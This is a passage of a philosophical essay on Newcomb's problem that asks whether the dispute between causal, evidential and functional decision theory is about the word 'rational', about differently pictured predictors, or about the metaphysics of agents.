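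This account also offers a reply to Parfit's objection that defining "should" as "maximizes expected value" turns a theory of choice into a tautology. According to Plunkett and Sundell, a speaker can say something true by her own definition and still make a controversial recommendation. Even if "athletes are human" is true by definition for one of the radio speakers, the other still has a reason to object.

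Bensinger made some explicit remarks of this kind in his 2019 exchange with Garfinkel. He said that if the case for CDT ultimately rests on a feeling of rightness, then "rational" is a poor word for what CDT recommends, because it picks out neither an important descriptive category nor a norm worth following. He also defended Yudkowsky's advice to either tie the word "rationality" to getting what one values or be ready to stop being "rational" as soon as it means throwing value away. Bensinger read this as advice about how to use the word, and denied that Yudkowsky was trying to analyze what it already means.

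Garfinkel thought that many philosophers were doing something else. They say explicitly that by "rational" they don't mean "winning", "satisfying my preferences" or anything similar, and he thought we should believe people who are so insistent about what they don't mean. Plunkett and Sundell reply to a similar worry by saying that speakers are often wrong about how their own language works. People might firmly believe that they are debating the real nature of torture when they are negotiating over how to use the word "torture". This is a good reply for ordinary speakers, but it is weaker for philosophers who have considered the proposed definitions and rejected them, although Plunkett and Sundell suggest in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that even debates within philosophy can fit their account.

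Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine normative dispute. The example of the caterers gives some reason to doubt that they are sufficient, since two people can negotiate over how to use "chips" without disagreeing about anything they value. In decision theory, a negotiation over "rational" matters because people also disagree about how to choose and whom to criticize, and we still need an account of that disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell separate the immediate topic of a dispute from the reason people enter it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. But this distinction leaves open whether there is a fact about which standard should guide choice.

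### What could make a principle correct

Garfinkel used "normative anti-realism" to mean the view that no claim about what people should do is true, either because all such claims are false or because they are not the kind of claim that can be true. If this view is right, R_CDT and its rivals are all incorrect.

Bensinger did not call himself an anti-realist, since he thought that "normative" and "rational" were too poorly defined for the question to be clear. But he asked what the correctness of a principle like Don't Make Things Worse could consist in, and he considered three answers that its defenders might give:

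- *It must come from something, but we don't know what yet.* He thought this was fine as a placeholder.
- *It is part of what human beings ultimately care about.* We could in principle check this by examining human brains, and an alien species might care about something else. He thought this was the right kind of answer, but he was extremely skeptical that people value the "warm glow of feeling causally efficacious" enough to outweigh other things of great value.
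- *Following it helps people get the other things they want.* He thought this was also the right kind of answer, but false, because UDT is more useful. A causal decision theorist can reply that this depends on which agents we compare.

Bensinger also described how talk about reasons could arise without any special normative facts. In his example, a robot revises its beliefs in light of what it observes and chooses actions that serve its goal. It could use a word for how strongly an observation supports a belief, or a belief supports an action. If it meets another robot and they agree on a joint goal to avoid fighting over resources, they can use the same word for whatever supports an action that serves the joint goal. When one robot tells the other that the time is a "reason" to have lunch, it may mean that it wants to eat or that eating would serve them both. Bensinger thought this captured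 a good part of how people use "reason". If he is right, two people could argue about what they have reason to do partly because they have different goals in mind. But this wouldn't explain a dispute between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who both just want money.

Garfinkel answered that he and many philosophers use "rational" for an irreducibly normative concept, one that nobody can usefully define in terms of preferences, results or anything else non-normative. He pointed out that a dictionary can't define every word without going in a circle. Some useful concepts must therefore lack a helpful definition, so the lack of one doesn't show that a concept is defective. He conceded that the lack of a helpful definition is a reason for suspicion, and that there are strong objections to the existence of irreducibly normative properties.

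Garfinkel thought that if those objections succeed, academic decision theorists have mostly been working on a question that has no real answer. Bensinger drew the milder conclusion that they might be wrong about the nature of rationality and still have learned a lot about choice. He compared them to ancient Greeks, some of whom believed that the planets were intelligent beings but still made many true and useful astronomical observations. Bensinger's conclusion seems right for much of decision theorists' work, since anyone can use Newcomb's problem and the formulas for CDT and EDT without believing in normative facts.

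### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Another participant in the exchange started from the conflict between Don't Make Things Worse and No Self-Effacement. No criterion of rightness seems to have every property we want, so perhaps none is perfect, just as no voting system is.

The comparison is with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. We might want such a rule to meet four conditions:

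1. It works for any combination of rankings that the voters submit.
2. It places A above B if every voter does.
3. Its ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two options.
4. No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no voting rule meets all four conditions. We can respond by asking which matter most for a particular election, without supposing that one rule is the true one. The participant suggested treating decision theory the same way. People could accept both that CDT satisfies Don't Make Things Worse and that UDT is the better policy overall, and the participant wondered what they would still disagree about.

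Garfinkel replied that we can give up No Self-Effacement and still believe that some decisions are rational. He compared this to the case of someone who thinks that a politician is an incompetent leader but is also successfully carrying out an evil long-term plan. If they notice the tension, they should probably stop believing that the politician is incompetent, but they have no reason to doubt that the politician exists.

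The participant answered that the politician clearly exists, whereas we have no particular reason to expect that exactly one criterion is correct. This is a fair objection to the example, but Garfinkel's main point still holds, because learning that rationality lacks one property we expected doesn't show that nothing is rational. It doesn't show that something is rational either, and Garfinkel found it "totally conceivable" that no criterion is correct. Arrow's theorem doesn't favor either of them, since someone who learns of it can also decide that one of the four conditions was never a requirement for a good voting rule.

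Voting also differs from Newcomb's problem because a country can elect its parliament by one rule and its president by another. A person facing the boxes must take either one or both, so she has to give one consideration priority even if no criterion is perfect.

The same participant suggested that normativity might be "a jumble of 15 overlapping things that sometimes come apart". This could explain why the concept seems to break down in strange cases. When rain is likely, taking an umbrella has the best expected effects, is the best news and follows the best policy, so we can usually use one word for all three. In the standard Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the best expected effects, but one-boxing is better news and the better policy. If the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, two-boxing has the best effects and is the best news, but one-boxing is still the best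 policy.

The suggestion is attractive because it explains why so many people are drawn to both answers. But someone who believes in a single correct criterion can explain this equally well. She can say that we have several rough guides to what is rational, which usually agree, and that only one of them is right when they disagree.

### Evidence from how people use the words

If the two sides have different concepts of rationality, we might expect evidence of this in how people use the word. Plunkett and Sundell treat a speaker's pattern of usage as crucial evidence of what she means, though they acknowledge that many philosophers also give weight to factors such as a word's history and how the rest of the community uses it.

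Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The relevant one, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, reads simply "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept or lean toward an answer and choose more than one. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, philosophers as a whole favored two boxes by only about eight percentage points. The 48 decision theorists who answered were much less divided, with 73% choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one.

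The question doesn't contain the word "rational", so the philosophers could give different answers without disagreeing about that word. But each had to decide whether to say what they would do, what they would advise or what they consider rational. The results therefore don't show how many of them interpreted the question the same way.

The gap between decision theorists and other philosophers doesn't show a difference in concepts either. Decision theorists may have learned to use "rational" in a causal sense. Or they may know the arguments for two-boxing better, and those arguments may be good. Or people who already find two-boxing obvious may be more likely to enter the field. The percentages fit all three explanations, and only the first involves a different concept.

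Psychologists have studied the word itself more directly. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, tested whether people distinguish "rational" from "reasonable". In one study, 239 online workers wrote down the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. They associated "rational" more with logic, analytical skill and suppressing emotion, and "reasonable" more with honesty, kindness and fairness. The researchers also examined over five billion words of online news and ran a series of experiments with economic games. Some of the results were:

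| What the researchers measured | "Rational" | "Reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 100 nouns most often following the word that were abstract or about an individual | 33% | 6% |
| Share of those nouns that concerned context, such as other people or timing | 4% | 40% |
| What 387 participants expected such a person to do in a prisoner's dilemma | 190 cooperate, 197 defect | 303 cooperate, 84 defect |
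| Average amount that people shared out of $10 after recalling a time when they had acted this way (1,116 participants) | $3.96 | $4.28 |

News writers were also 1.41 times as likely to put "the" before phrases like "rational thing to do" as before the same phrases with "reasonable". They were 3.84 times as likely to use "a" with "reasonable" as with "rational". This suggests people tend to expect a single rational choice but allow for several reasonable ones.

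The distinction also appears outside North America. In Pakistan, the researchers asked bank employees, street merchants and rural people who relied mostly on barter how much of a sum of money a rational person and a reasonable person would each share with a stranger. Overall, participants expected the reasonable person to share more. The difference was clear among the merchants and the rural participants, but smaller and not statistically significant among the bank employees.

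*The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 2,130 participants in English-speaking samples and 697 Mandarin speakers in China. In one study, 465 people each listed five adjectives for a person with sound judgment. "Rational" was the fifth most common answer, with 61 mentions, and "reasonable" was tenth, with 49. People regarded both as careful deliberation rather than intuition. They preferred rational deliberation for roles with well-defined tasks, and reasonable deliberation for roles that require interpretation. The choice of word also affected whether people sorted objects by a single rule or by overall similarity.

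These studies support part of Plunkett and Sundell's account. People have more than one standard of good judgment, and the word we use can influence which one they apply. The word also affects whom they trust with a decision. In the 2020 studies, participants tended to want a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other party. So people have practical reasons to care which choices get called "rational".

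But the difference between "rational" and "reasonable" doesn't match the difference between CDT and EDT. Both theories require maximizing expected value, calculated by a formula, and Newcomb's problem is well-defined, with every payoff and probability given. By these folk standards, both are theories of rational choice rather than reasonable choice. The economic games also involved no predictors. Participants split almost evenly over what a rational person would do in the prisoner's dilemma. Those who expected cooperation might have thought that a rational person treats her own choice as evidence of the other player's, which resembles EDT. But they might instead have thought that she cares about others or expects to be repaid later, neither of which resembles EDT.

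Asking one-boxers and two-boxers about many more cases would not by itself show that they have different concepts of rationality. In the Secretariat example, we infer that the speakers have different concepts because they use "athlete" differently even though they know all the relevant facts. One-boxers and two-boxers also agree on the contents of the problem and the forecast's accuracy. But if there is a further fact about which choice is rational, at least one side doesn't know all the relevant facts, and the two sides could share a concept and disagree about what it applies to. We can't use the Secretariat argument to rule this out without assuming that there is no such fact.

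### Choosing a concept rationally

If the dispute is about which concept of rationality we *should* use, we can ask how to choose one rationally. Suppose an agent is already in front of the boxes, the predictor has made its forecast, and the agent is deciding whether to adopt a causal or an evidential concept of rationality and act on it. Adopting a concept is itself an act, so we can apply the formulas of CDT and EDT to it. According to CDT, adopting the causal concept is better by $1,000, since it leads the agent to take both boxes and can't affect what is in them. According to EDT, adopting the evidential concept is worth $990,000 and adopting the causal one is worth $11,000, assuming the forecast is 99% likely to match whatever the agent then does. Each theory recommends its own concept, so the original dispute recurs with the same numbers.

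If the prediction has not yet been made, both theories recommend adopting the evidential concept, so people on both sides could agree to teach it to children who will face predictors later. As with the engineer's machine, this agreement doesn't help someone whose boxes are already prepared.

Plunkett and Sundell discuss a related problem for basic normative terms, which we can't explain using other normative terms. We can coherently ask how we should use "athlete", but to ask how we should use "should", we have to use the concept in question. They concede that people who disagree using such terms may therefore have to mean the same thing by them. Philosophers disagree about whether "rational" is one of these terms, because some explain rationality in terms of goodness and others do the reverse.

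This gives people who think the dispute is about a single question a strong reply. If "rational" is a basic term, a metalinguistic account of it may be incoherent. If it is not basic, we can negotiate over the word, but we need a term like "should" to state what we are negotiating about. Either way, the parties end up with a normative question they both understand. For the agent in front of the boxes, "Which concept should guide my choice now?" and "What should I do?" have the same practical upshot, because the answer to one settles the other.

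The best reply from the other side is that the regress can end in a disagreement that no fact settles. Plunkett and Sundell allow for disagreements between plans as well as beliefs. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can share the word "should" and use it to express conflicting plans for what to do in front of the boxes. They would then really disagree, and each could give reasons for her plan, but there might be nothing that makes one plan correct. The regress is also not a special problem for people who think we are choosing between concepts. Anyone who defends a criterion of rational choice has to rely on some standard, and in the calculation above, CDT's standard supports CDT and EDT's supports EDT.

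A two-boxer who accepts this second answer can still criticize one-boxers and urge them to take the extra $1,000. But she can no longer say that they have overlooked a fact about rationality, unless she means only that one-boxing fails to meet a standard they don't accept.

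## The view that the two sides picture different situations

In Newcomb's problem, one person might imagine a godlike predictor and another a shrewd psychologist. They could share a concept of rationality and still choose differently, because they would be thinking about different situations. On this view, the disagreement comes from an incomplete description of the problem rather than from the word "rational", and a fuller description would resolve it.

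### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem treats two games as one, though nobody can play both at once. Benford knew Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. The two games relate them in different ways:

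Fearful's game: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist's game: P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

In Fearful's game, the predictor's method fixes P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each choice. The agent controls only P(y), the probability of each choice. If the method is accurate enough, she does best to take only the opaque box. In Realist's game, the predictor controls P(g), the probability of each prediction, and the agent sets P(y) independently of it, so she does best to take both boxes, whatever P(g) is.

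The two games can't be combined. Suppose an agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4, whatever the prediction, and the predictor forecasts "both" 90% of the time. The forecast will be right for 90% of her two-box choices and only 10% of her one-box choices. When the choice is independent of the prediction, these two rates add up to 100%, so they can't both be 99%, or even 51%. The only exception is an agent who is certain to choose one way, because then one of the rates never applies. Wolpert and Benford conclude that neither the payoffs nor the predictor's exact accuracy has anything to do with the paradox. Once we specify which game is being played, the best choice is clear.

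They also think the order of events is irrelevant. The predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what he does, while Realist would be confident that he could hide it.

This view accurately describes people who think a determined chooser could reduce the predictor to guessing, since they are playing Realist's game. But most two-boxers don't think that. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that Realist's game drops the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's having some skill. A choice and a prediction can be correlated because they have common causes, even if the choice doesn't affect the prediction. CDT's argument for taking both boxes requires only that the choice have no such effect. A two-boxer can therefore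 accept that the predictor is 99% accurate, expect to find the opaque box empty, and still take both.

The claim about the order of events has a similar problem. If the predictor fills the box after watching the agent choose, then her choice causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing. Wolpert and Benford see it as an advantage that their analysis doesn't need the controversial notion of causality, but the usual case for two-boxing depends on that notion.

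### Bermúdez's challenge

Other philosophers have doubted that any real situation fits the story. Ahmed called it science fiction that no real person will ever face. Bermúdez examined real-life situations proposed as Newcomb problems and argued that none qualifies. He challenged anyone who thinks that Newcomb's problem should make us rethink evidential theories to "provide a fully described decision problem" that meets the conditions, and to explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

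Neal takes up this challenge. He blames 57 years without a consensus on a failure to view the problem in concrete terms, where common-sense intuitions clearly apply. He begins with thirteen conditions, which come to this:

- *The choosers* are human beings. They come from a group that includes people who would take one box, people who would take both, and people inclined to think carefully.
- *The predictor* is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It may examine the choosers, but not in a way that harms them or changes their thinking, apart from ordinary effects like boredom.
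- *The order of events* is the usual one, but the chooser must have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, and she can still change her mind.
- *The accuracy*, R, is the same for people who take one box and people who take both.
- *The chooser's knowledge* includes the setup and R, but not the prediction. Nothing else she knows should rationally change how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right, given either choice.
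- *The chooser's aims* concern only money, which she values in proportion to its amount, and only this one episode.

The hardest condition to meet is that nothing else the chooser knows should matter. Neal illustrates it with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so before she chooses she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her situation is essentially the version with two transparent boxes, where EDT also recommends taking both.

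### A predictor that sorts people into groups

Neal's own predictor needs no special powers. It sorts people into 16 groups using four ordinary facts: whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The predictor also needs to know how common each group is and what share of its members take one box.

Suppose people fall into two groups. In the larger group, which contains 80% of people, 5% take one box. In the smaller group, 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each group's majority choice, it will correctly predict 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9% of the larger group, which gives an accuracy of about 77.0% for both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000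 and two-boxing at $231,000, while CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

Neal invented these proportions, and others he tries allow a maximum accuracy of 70.7% or 94.1%. These figures illustrate the method and don't estimate how well it would predict real people. But the two theories conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%, and it would be surprising if groups of people differed in almost every other habit but not in this one.

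There is also a little experimental evidence. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. Of the participants, 65% took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

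Gathering the data would require some deceit, because the predictor can become reliable only after learning what people do when they believe it already is. Neal suggests bribing people to vouch for a false track record, then adjusting the advertised accuracy until it matches what the method can achieve. He admits that the two might not match at any figure above 50.05%, though he thinks this unlikely.

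The chooser must also not know too much. If she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, she can infer the likely contents of the box, as the philosophy student did. Neal proves that the condition on her knowledge holds exactly if she has no idea which group she is in and knows nothing else relevant. In intermediate cases it may hold only roughly. In one calculation, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the chooser knows her group and its size but has no idea how its members choose. She should think the prediction 63.1% likely to be right if her group contains 20% of people, and 71.7% likely if it contains 80%. EDT still recommends one-boxing in both cases.

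Real people know much more about themselves, and Neal leaves open whether they would meet the condition. A chooser who has just thought of an unusual argument for two-boxing might doubt that the predictor foresaw it. Neal thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine the case without anything fantastic. This seems a fair answer to Bermúdez, since a rational person who doesn't know which group they belong to could have the required probabilities.

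### The impersonal version

Neal thinks people should take both boxes when the predictor works this way. He starts from the smoking lesion case, in which nearly everyone agrees that it is fine to smoke. EDT can often allow smoking too, because a person who notices her desire to smoke has already learned that she probably has the lesion. Neal therefore imagines a lesion that affects which decision rule people use but not their desires, so that they learn they probably have it only when they decide. He still thinks it is right to smoke, though EDT now seems to recommend against it. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also make people smoke when they had never heard of the correlation.

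Neal next considers an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose it samples the adults of Toronto and puts the million in every opaque box if most of them would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. The participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but they don't know which.

A participant who considers both shares equally likely, and herself typical, will treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, the probability that she lives in a one-boxing city is:

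(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both, the box is 80% likely to be empty, by the same reasoning. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as in the standard problem, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

But the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" seems to fail here. If anyone in Toronto gets the million, everyone does, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. This is the best part of Neal's case, because one-boxing is still good news even though one-boxers no longer end up richer than two-boxers, as they usually do in Newcomb's problem.

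An evidential decision theorist can bring the taunt back by comparing people in different cities. Suppose there are many equally big cities, with 80% one-boxers in half of them and 20% in the other half. Then 80% of all one-boxers live in the first half, where the boxes are full, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. Neal considers a similar comparison for the prisoner's dilemma and answers that people have no control over which group they belong to. That answer is reasonable, but it is part of the old dispute about which agents to compare, and describing the predictor in detail hasn't settled that dispute.

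Neal also has an explanation of why people take one box. In a realistic case, countless common influences could link a person's choice to the prediction. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps skill at logic. A participant doesn't know which of these differences the predictor uses or how they affect her. Neal thinks that if she knew all the causal links, she would clearly see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the links are, she should take both even without knowing them.

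The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a gene that lets the predictor forecast people's choices. He says that after a test for the gene, anyone would take both boxes whatever the result, so nobody needs the test to decide. Ahmed replied that the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the box before the test but not after it, so it can be rational to choose differently. Assuming that this change doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed and Neal can agree on every detail of how the predictor works and still disagree about whether the change matters.

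### When the predictor simulates the chooser

Sorting people into groups won't predict their choices with 99.99% accuracy, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts and surroundings could be that accurate. He also assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works rather than what it is made of. On that view, the simulated chooser is conscious, and she can't tell that she isn't the real one.

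Suppose you are equally likely to be either. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real opaque box. According to CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does, provided you care how much money the real chooser gets. If you don't care, CDT recommends acting as if you were real and taking both. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since your thoughts are nearly identical to the real chooser's. He also grants that this may not count as a Newcomb problem, because you can't be sure the real boxes are already full. If simulation is impossible, or if the simulated chooser isn't conscious, his argument for one-boxing doesn't apply.

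Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version. One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost perfect, but on his account CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case, so its appeal is no evidence for EDT. This suggests that in some arguments about Newcomb's problem both sides are right, because one is picturing a predictor that runs a simulation and the other a predictor who is a good judge of character.

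This view can't explain the whole dispute, though. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one. If so, those people aren't relying on the idea that they might be in a simulation. Neal attributes their choice to confusion about complicated causes, but they might simply accept EDT.

### Price and Liu on what counts as a cause

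CDT would also recommend one-boxing if taking one box caused the million to be there. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018), Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that two-boxers can't simply assume that taking one box doesn't cause this. They begin with an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. He investigates and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying "Click!" so that nobody will have sent him a bill the day before.

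Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. The man would save tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever is in the envelope, but people who pay get no bills. Dummett called this connection "quasi-causal" in 1954. By 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation, and if we do too, even CDT recommends paying.

A two-boxer who objects has to say how we can tell what causes what. She might use a criterion that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. But then she has to explain why an agent should follow that rule when people who ignore it do better. Or she might define causation from the agent's perspective, so that A causes B, roughly, if it would be rational for someone who wants B to do A in order to bring it about. Then we can't know whether one-boxing causes the million until we know whether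 one-boxing is rational, so CDT can't tell us which choice to make.

Price and Liu favor the definition from the agent's perspective, and they compare it to Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that guiding rational belief was essential to chance. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. But suppose a reliable crystal ball shows you that the coin will land tails. Lewis and the philosopher Ned Hall would both bet on tails, but Lewis would say that the rule has an exception here, while Hall would say that the rule still holds and that the chance of heads isn't 50%.

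Price and Liu think we have the same two options in Newcomb's problem. We can say that CDT has an exception, or that causation is unusual here and CDT recommends one box. We take one box either way, and the options differ only in how we use the word "cause". On this view, not every correlation is causal. In the smoking case, people who quit to lower their risk of cancer have the gene just as often as smokers do, so quitting doesn't lower their risk, and smoking still doesn't count as a cause of cancer.

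According to Price and Liu, stipulating that causation in the story works in the ordinary way only raises the question of why an agent in such a strange situation should care about ordinary causation.

This is a hard question for causal decision theorists, but the proposed reconciliation isn't neutral. The choice between the two ways of using "cause" is verbal, as Price and Liu say, yet both ways assume that we should take one box. A two-boxer can also define causation by what is rational, and if she thinks it is rational to take both boxes, she will conclude that one-boxing doesn't cause the million. Price and Liu say that only the evidential account of rationality would presumably be available at this point, and that one-boxers end up richer. But two-boxers have never accepted that ending up richer shows who chose well.

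Price and Liu's view also implies that if one-boxing is rational in Neal's Toronto, then taking one box today causes most of the people the predictor sampled last month to have taken one box. They could accept this, as Dummett accepted that "Click!" keeps people from having posted bills. But most people would probably take it as a reason to separate causation from evidence again.

### "I am an algorithm"

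Newcomb's story also leaves open what the agent is. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant contrasts the view that "I am an algorithm" with the view that "I am a physical object". He thinks most decision theorists haven't really considered the algorithm view, and he reads the 2017 FDT paper mostly as an attempt to argue for it. Bensinger agreed that this was the paper's main subject.

If I am an algorithm that the predictor ran to make her forecast yesterday, I was involved in the forecast, but if I am a physical object, I wasn't. Two people can therefore agree that an agent should consider everything that depends on her but disagree about how many boxes to take, because they disagree about what an agent is.

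*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, which quotes Garrabrant, is a July 2026 post by the author who proposed "commitment theory". It returns to the blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. The author asks why someone who has already received the threat, and never committed to anything, should refuse. The post offers three answers:

- *Other realities exist.* You are in a branch of reality where the threat was made, and by refusing you prevent it in other branches.
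- *You can change the past.* There is only one reality, but refusing makes it the case that the threat never came, or makes this reality impossible.
- *You are an abstract computation.* What you are deciding is the output of a mathematical object, and that output determines whether the threat occurs in the physical world.

The author thinks something like these ideas is true. But they are metaphysical claims that most people won't accept without argument, and the author complains that defenders of FDT usually leave them unstated. Both sides then argue about what "rational" and "decision theory" should mean, when they actually disagree about metaphysics.

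The author sets aside predictors who simulate people in detail, since you could then refuse the blackmailer because you might be in the simulation. This is Neal's argument, and it requires no unusual metaphysics. But FDT is supposed to recommend refusing even when the predictor is poor, perhaps 60% accurate. Some defenders reply that if your decision function is simple enough, even a crude model of you runs it, so you may exist only in the predictor's head. The author objects that you are having the full experience of being blackmailed, and to get FDT's answer you would have to give that fact no weight.

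Wei Dai commented that his first post on UDT had stated its assumptions openly. The post described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and suggested that a decision theory should by default allow for the possibility that all mathematical structures physically exist. He agreed that the presentation of FDT had downplayed this.

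His post also raised the possibility that we might care directly about mathematical structures whether or not they physically exist. The 2026 post treats this kind of move as a formal trick, on the grounds that nobody would care about something they didn't feel was real in some way. But if one agent refuses to pay because she cares about what happens in other possible worlds, and another pays because she cares only about this one, they have different aims and could both be choosing rationally.

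The author also seems too quick to assume that the metaphysics would settle the matter. A causal decision theorist could believe in other branches and care about the people in them, and still point out that her refusal has no effect there. To justify refusing, we also need the claim that an agent should count what happens in those branches as depending on her choice, which is close to what the theories already disagreed about.

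The metaphysics is stranger when the uncertainty is about mathematics. We might refuse to rule out worlds in which a coin landed the other way because we think those worlds exist. If the predictor instead uses a digit of pi that neither party knows, an agent that is updateless about the digit has to give weight to worlds where pi is different. A comment on the post notes that it seems to make no sense to say that those impossible worlds exist too.

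### What a full description leaves open

Some details can change a theory's advice, so they are worth asking for. If Neal is right, a causal decision theorist should take both boxes if the predictor sorts people into groups, but only one if the predictor simulates them. Demski goes further and wants the description of a problem to include how agents come to face it. People who leave out such details may be disagreeing only about which situation to imagine.

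More detail can also show that a theory's advice is unclear. Neal doesn't know what FDT recommends when the predictor sorts people into groups, since no part of that process models the agent's decision function. If FDT recommends taking both boxes, its followers will do no better than causal decision theorists in that case and can no longer say that their theory makes them richer in Newcomb's problem. If it recommends taking one box, it must count the people who supplied the predictor's data as running the agent's own decision function, which Neal finds rather extravagant.

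The kind of chooser people picture may also matter. Neal excludes AI systems because a predictor could copy a digital program exactly and run it in an identical artificial environment. He isn't sure that the right choice for such a system is the right choice for a human. For instance, it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. Bensinger thought the question was the same for brains and machines. But someone who pictures a program that anyone can copy will probably find "I am an algorithm" more natural than someone who pictures a game show contestant would.

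The two sides can still disagree once we specify all of this. Suppose the chooser is human, the predictor sorts people into groups with 77% accuracy, nobody simulates anyone, and the chooser doesn't know her group. EDT recommends one box, CDT recommends both, and their defenders have nothing more to learn about the situation. Adding that one-boxing causes the million, or that the agent is an algorithm whose output settles the forecast, would only build one side's view into the description, and a two-boxer could reply that this is a different case.

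## Restating the dispute without the word "rational"

In a LessWrong debate about functional decision theory (FDT), omnizoid called FDT "flatly crazy as a theory of rationality" in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. A commenter asked him to explain the dispute to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational" and had no special respect for his society's academics. As far as the commenter could tell, the two sides already agreed about how everyone would fare, so it was unclear what they disagreed about. FDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem than agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT). CDT agents do better once they have received a blackmailer's threat, but FDT agents receive fewer threats.

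Another reader suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". We can then ask which act is most useful in a given situation, or we can ask which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend in that situation. According to this reader, CDT answers the first question and FDT answers something like the second. The answers can differ because it can be useful to have an algorithm that sometimes picks acts that aren't useful.

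This is close to a plainer version of Garfinkel's distinction between a criterion and a procedure, and the foreigner would learn something from it. But it wouldn't tell a foreigner facing the two boxes how many to take. "Useful" is also less neutral than it looks, because the reader treats usefulness as a causal notion, which makes two-boxing the most useful act almost by definition. Someone who takes one box because of evidential decision theory (EDT) isn't answering either question.

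omnizoid's opponent doesn't accept that there are two questions at all. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, says that asking what sort of agent to be is the same as asking what to decide in a given situation, because nobody can do something without having a decision procedure that leads to it. This argument seems too quick. Anyone who takes one box is a one-boxer at that moment, but the million depends on what the predictor found earlier. Still, we can't reconcile Heighn with omnizoid by giving each of them a different question if Heighn thinks they are the same question.

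### Barring the word

The commenter's request is an informal version of a test that Chalmers published in 2011 in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Bar the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was, with one important exception.

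Suppose two people disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer. If we bar the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is about more than a word. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and we bar "planet", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about. They might disagree about how astronomers ought to use the word, but Chalmers doesn't count this, because it affects the original question only through the meaning of "planet".

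*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky 2008) recommends the same technique, named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Its example is an argument about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. One person means acoustic vibrations and the other means an auditory experience, so they no longer disagree once they stop saying "sound". Yudkowsky also rules out short synonyms and warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, which is a good reason to be wary of replacing "rational" with "useful".

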